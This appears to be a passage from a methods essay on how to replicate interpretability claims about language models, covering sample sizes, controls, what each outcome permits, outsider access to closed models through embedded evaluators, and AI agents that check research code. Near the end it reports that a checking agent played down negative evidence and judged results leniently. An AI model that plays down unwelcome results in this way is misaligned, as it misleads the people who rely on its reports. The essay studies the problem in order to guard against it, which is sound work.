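More prompts per country cannot make up for too few countries. At a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of prompts about one country is equivalent to only 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent trials, so at least 23 countries are needed. Differences between injected concepts in the Gemma study suggest that the correlation can be much higher. The failed replication on Llama 3.1 405B used 400 injections but only two concepts. At a correlation of 0.3, those injections are equivalent to at most 7 independent trials, and no successes in 7 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 35 percent.

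Using three controls increases the number of trials needed again, because the swap has to beat all of them. If each comparison has a 20 percent chance of missing a real difference, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 60 percent. To keep that total at 20 percent or less, each comparison needs a power of about 93 percent, which takes about 114 independent trials per arm. With ten trials per country, that becomes about 420 trials from 42 countries. If the swap did no better than a control with a success rate of 5 percent, a study of this size would end in a verdict of failure about 93 percent of the time.

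If a control never produces the effect in n trials, the true rate p could still be above zero, since the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5 percent gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. Lindsey's 100 trials without a false claim of detection are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 3 percent, and Lederman and Mahowald's 30 on Qwen with a rate of up to about 10 percent. Showing that a rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 trials without the effect, and each trial has to be one that could have turned out differently. If the model always picks its most likely word, asking the same question 300 times counts as only one trial, because the answer is the same each time.

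### What each outcome permits

The team numbers each run before starting it and publishes every run, including the pilot, crashes and runs stopped early. A gap in the numbering would then show that a run had been left out. For each trial, the team publishes the prompt, the setting, the raw answer and the score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends sharing the recorded activations as well, so that later researchers can pool several studies.

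| Outcome | Strongest sentence it permits |
|---|---|
| The authors' code fails to run | The reported numbers remain unchecked; the claim is neither stronger nor weaker for it |
| The authors' code gives the reported numbers | The released code and data produce those numbers |
| A reimplementation agrees on the original prompts | The published method has this effect on M with these prompts, and a bug in the original package is an unlikely explanation |
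| The positive control fails | This set-up could not test the claim |
| A control matches the effect | The intervention changes M's answers, but that is not evidence that M uses a representation of the country |
| The interval reaches zero but not 10 points | Any advantage of the swap over this control is smaller than the claim requires |
| The swap beats every control on new prompts, and decoding beats the randomised copies | M represents the country and uses it to answer questions of the kinds tested |
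| The same happens in N | Both models do this, so it is not peculiar to M |

One study can produce several of these outcomes. If the numbers reproduce and a reimplementation agrees, but a control also matches the effect, the team can say about M only what the table's sentence for the control allows. No outcome in the table supports the claim "M is aware of the country", which would need a definition of awareness and tests derived from it.

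### When only the developer can run the model

For a claim about Claude, outsiders can write the plan, the prompts and the code, but only Anthropic can run the experiment. This is normal for commercial models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports that its authors know of no closed model that gives researchers access to its internal states. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. The conference checklist printed with Trott's paper states that researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results" even for closed models. A developer can provide such a path in several ways, each of which allows different tests.

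| What the developer provides | What outsiders can test | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Every raw output, with the prompts and scoring rules | The counts, the grading, and whether any numbered runs are missing | That the outputs came from the stated model and interventions |
| Activations for prompts the outsiders wrote | Whether X is decodable, with shuffled labels as a control | That these are the right activations; whether the model uses X |
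| Supervised access, in which outsiders specify the interventions and the developer's computers carry them out | The whole design, if it includes randomised copies | That the computers did what the outsiders asked |

Outsiders can test whether the model uses X only through supervised access. They can reduce the trust this requires by running the positive control, which shows that interventions reach the output, and by comparing the model's unmodified answers with those of the public version. For the Jacobian lens, the developer would also have to supply the fitted matrices or let outsiders compute gradients.

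Developers have a legitimate security concern. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that someone with access to activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct some of a model's parameters. It suggests that external researchers work on site or through an interface that keeps the parameters on the developer's servers. Hospitals and banks handle sensitive records in similar ways. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "clean rooms", which are isolated environments for analysing confidential material.

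Some outsiders gained access of this kind in late 2026. After the summer's security incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. On 16 November, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Goodfire's work is the closest to what a replication needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to analyse the insides of OpenAI's models. But they will mainly monitor and debug training, and mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz comments that this looks much like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which readers would want to know if Goodfire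 ever confirmed one of OpenAI's claims.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives more detailed terms for six weeks of work from early December, without payment from OpenAI. Transluce's staff may use a handful of models, read their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before answering) and examine OpenAI's alignment tests. The list does not mention activations. OpenAI decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI has not released, but it can report which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls a similar right to explain the limits of the work essential.

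*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published by Reuters in October, reported that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, a company owned by Accenture, but that the two had not yet agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. If a new evaluator's report needed that approval, readers could not tell whether a failed replication had gone unpublished.

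The tasks OpenAI announced do not include replicating a published claim about a model's internal states, but the arrangements could be extended to cover this. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) already proposes that evaluators test developers' specific safety claims and report the outcome publicly. A replication also needs less access than a general assessment. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that OpenAI's evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages and can speak only to approved employees. A team that swaps Peru for Japan needs neither kind of access. Its main results are a few success rates, which reveal much less about how a company builds its models than training records do. The team does need permission to change activations and a guarantee,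 before the first run, that it may publish the result.

### Cost, and checkers that share errors

The work involved may deter people from replicating an ordinary paper this way, but computing need not be the obstacle when the method is already fitted and the models are open. The real swap and three controls, with 420 trials each, require 1,680 runs per model. Two models would take less than five hours, assuming five seconds per run. The pilot, the randomised copies and the comparison of the two programs add to this, and very large models take longer. Most of the work is in writing the prompts, programming the method again and checking the code.

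Coding agents have made much of that work easier. One of them rebuilt the Jacobian lens fairly well for Nanda. Bai and colleagues report that MechEvalAgent, their system for checking interpretability research, usually took less than half an hour to check a project produced by another agent. It could also be more accurate than human judges, who criticised one project for switching to another model without a reason. MechEvalAgent read the code and found that the switch happened only when the first model failed to load.

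People still caught things that the agent missed. In a project on multilingual instructions, the report gave a neuron's average effect across several tasks as +0.13, but a human judge noticed that the number came from the translation task alone. Agents also tend to judge results leniently. Bai and colleagues saw their agent play down negative evidence when the instructions did not clearly define failure. Fixing the criteria in advance makes this less likely, because a program can then compute the verdict from the scores.

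Shared errors are harder to deal with, since two agents built on the same model may misread the same sentence in the same way. The overlap between two checkers' findings can roughly indicate how many failures both missed. The human judges found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others, for a total of 118. If the two searched independently, the agent should have found about the same share of all failures as it did of the humans' failures, 67/87. The total would then be about 118 × 87/67, or 153. Together they found 138, so both would have missed about 15.

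The estimate is reliable only if errors are found independently. Suppose a project has 100 errors, and two copies of one agent both find the same 60. The calculation gives a total of 60, even though both copies missed the other 40. Agreement between copies of one agent is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct. The estimate also counts every complaint as a real failure, which is doubtful for some of the agent's complaints.

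Bai and colleagues suggest combining different models in future. Models from different developers may still have learned the same mistakes from similar public code, so the team should measure what its checkers miss. It can plant known errors in copies of the program, such as reading the layer after the intended one or changing the wrong token, and count how many each checker finds. The code that chooses the layer and performs the swap may be only a few dozen lines long, so a person can write it without an agent, even if agents write the rest.
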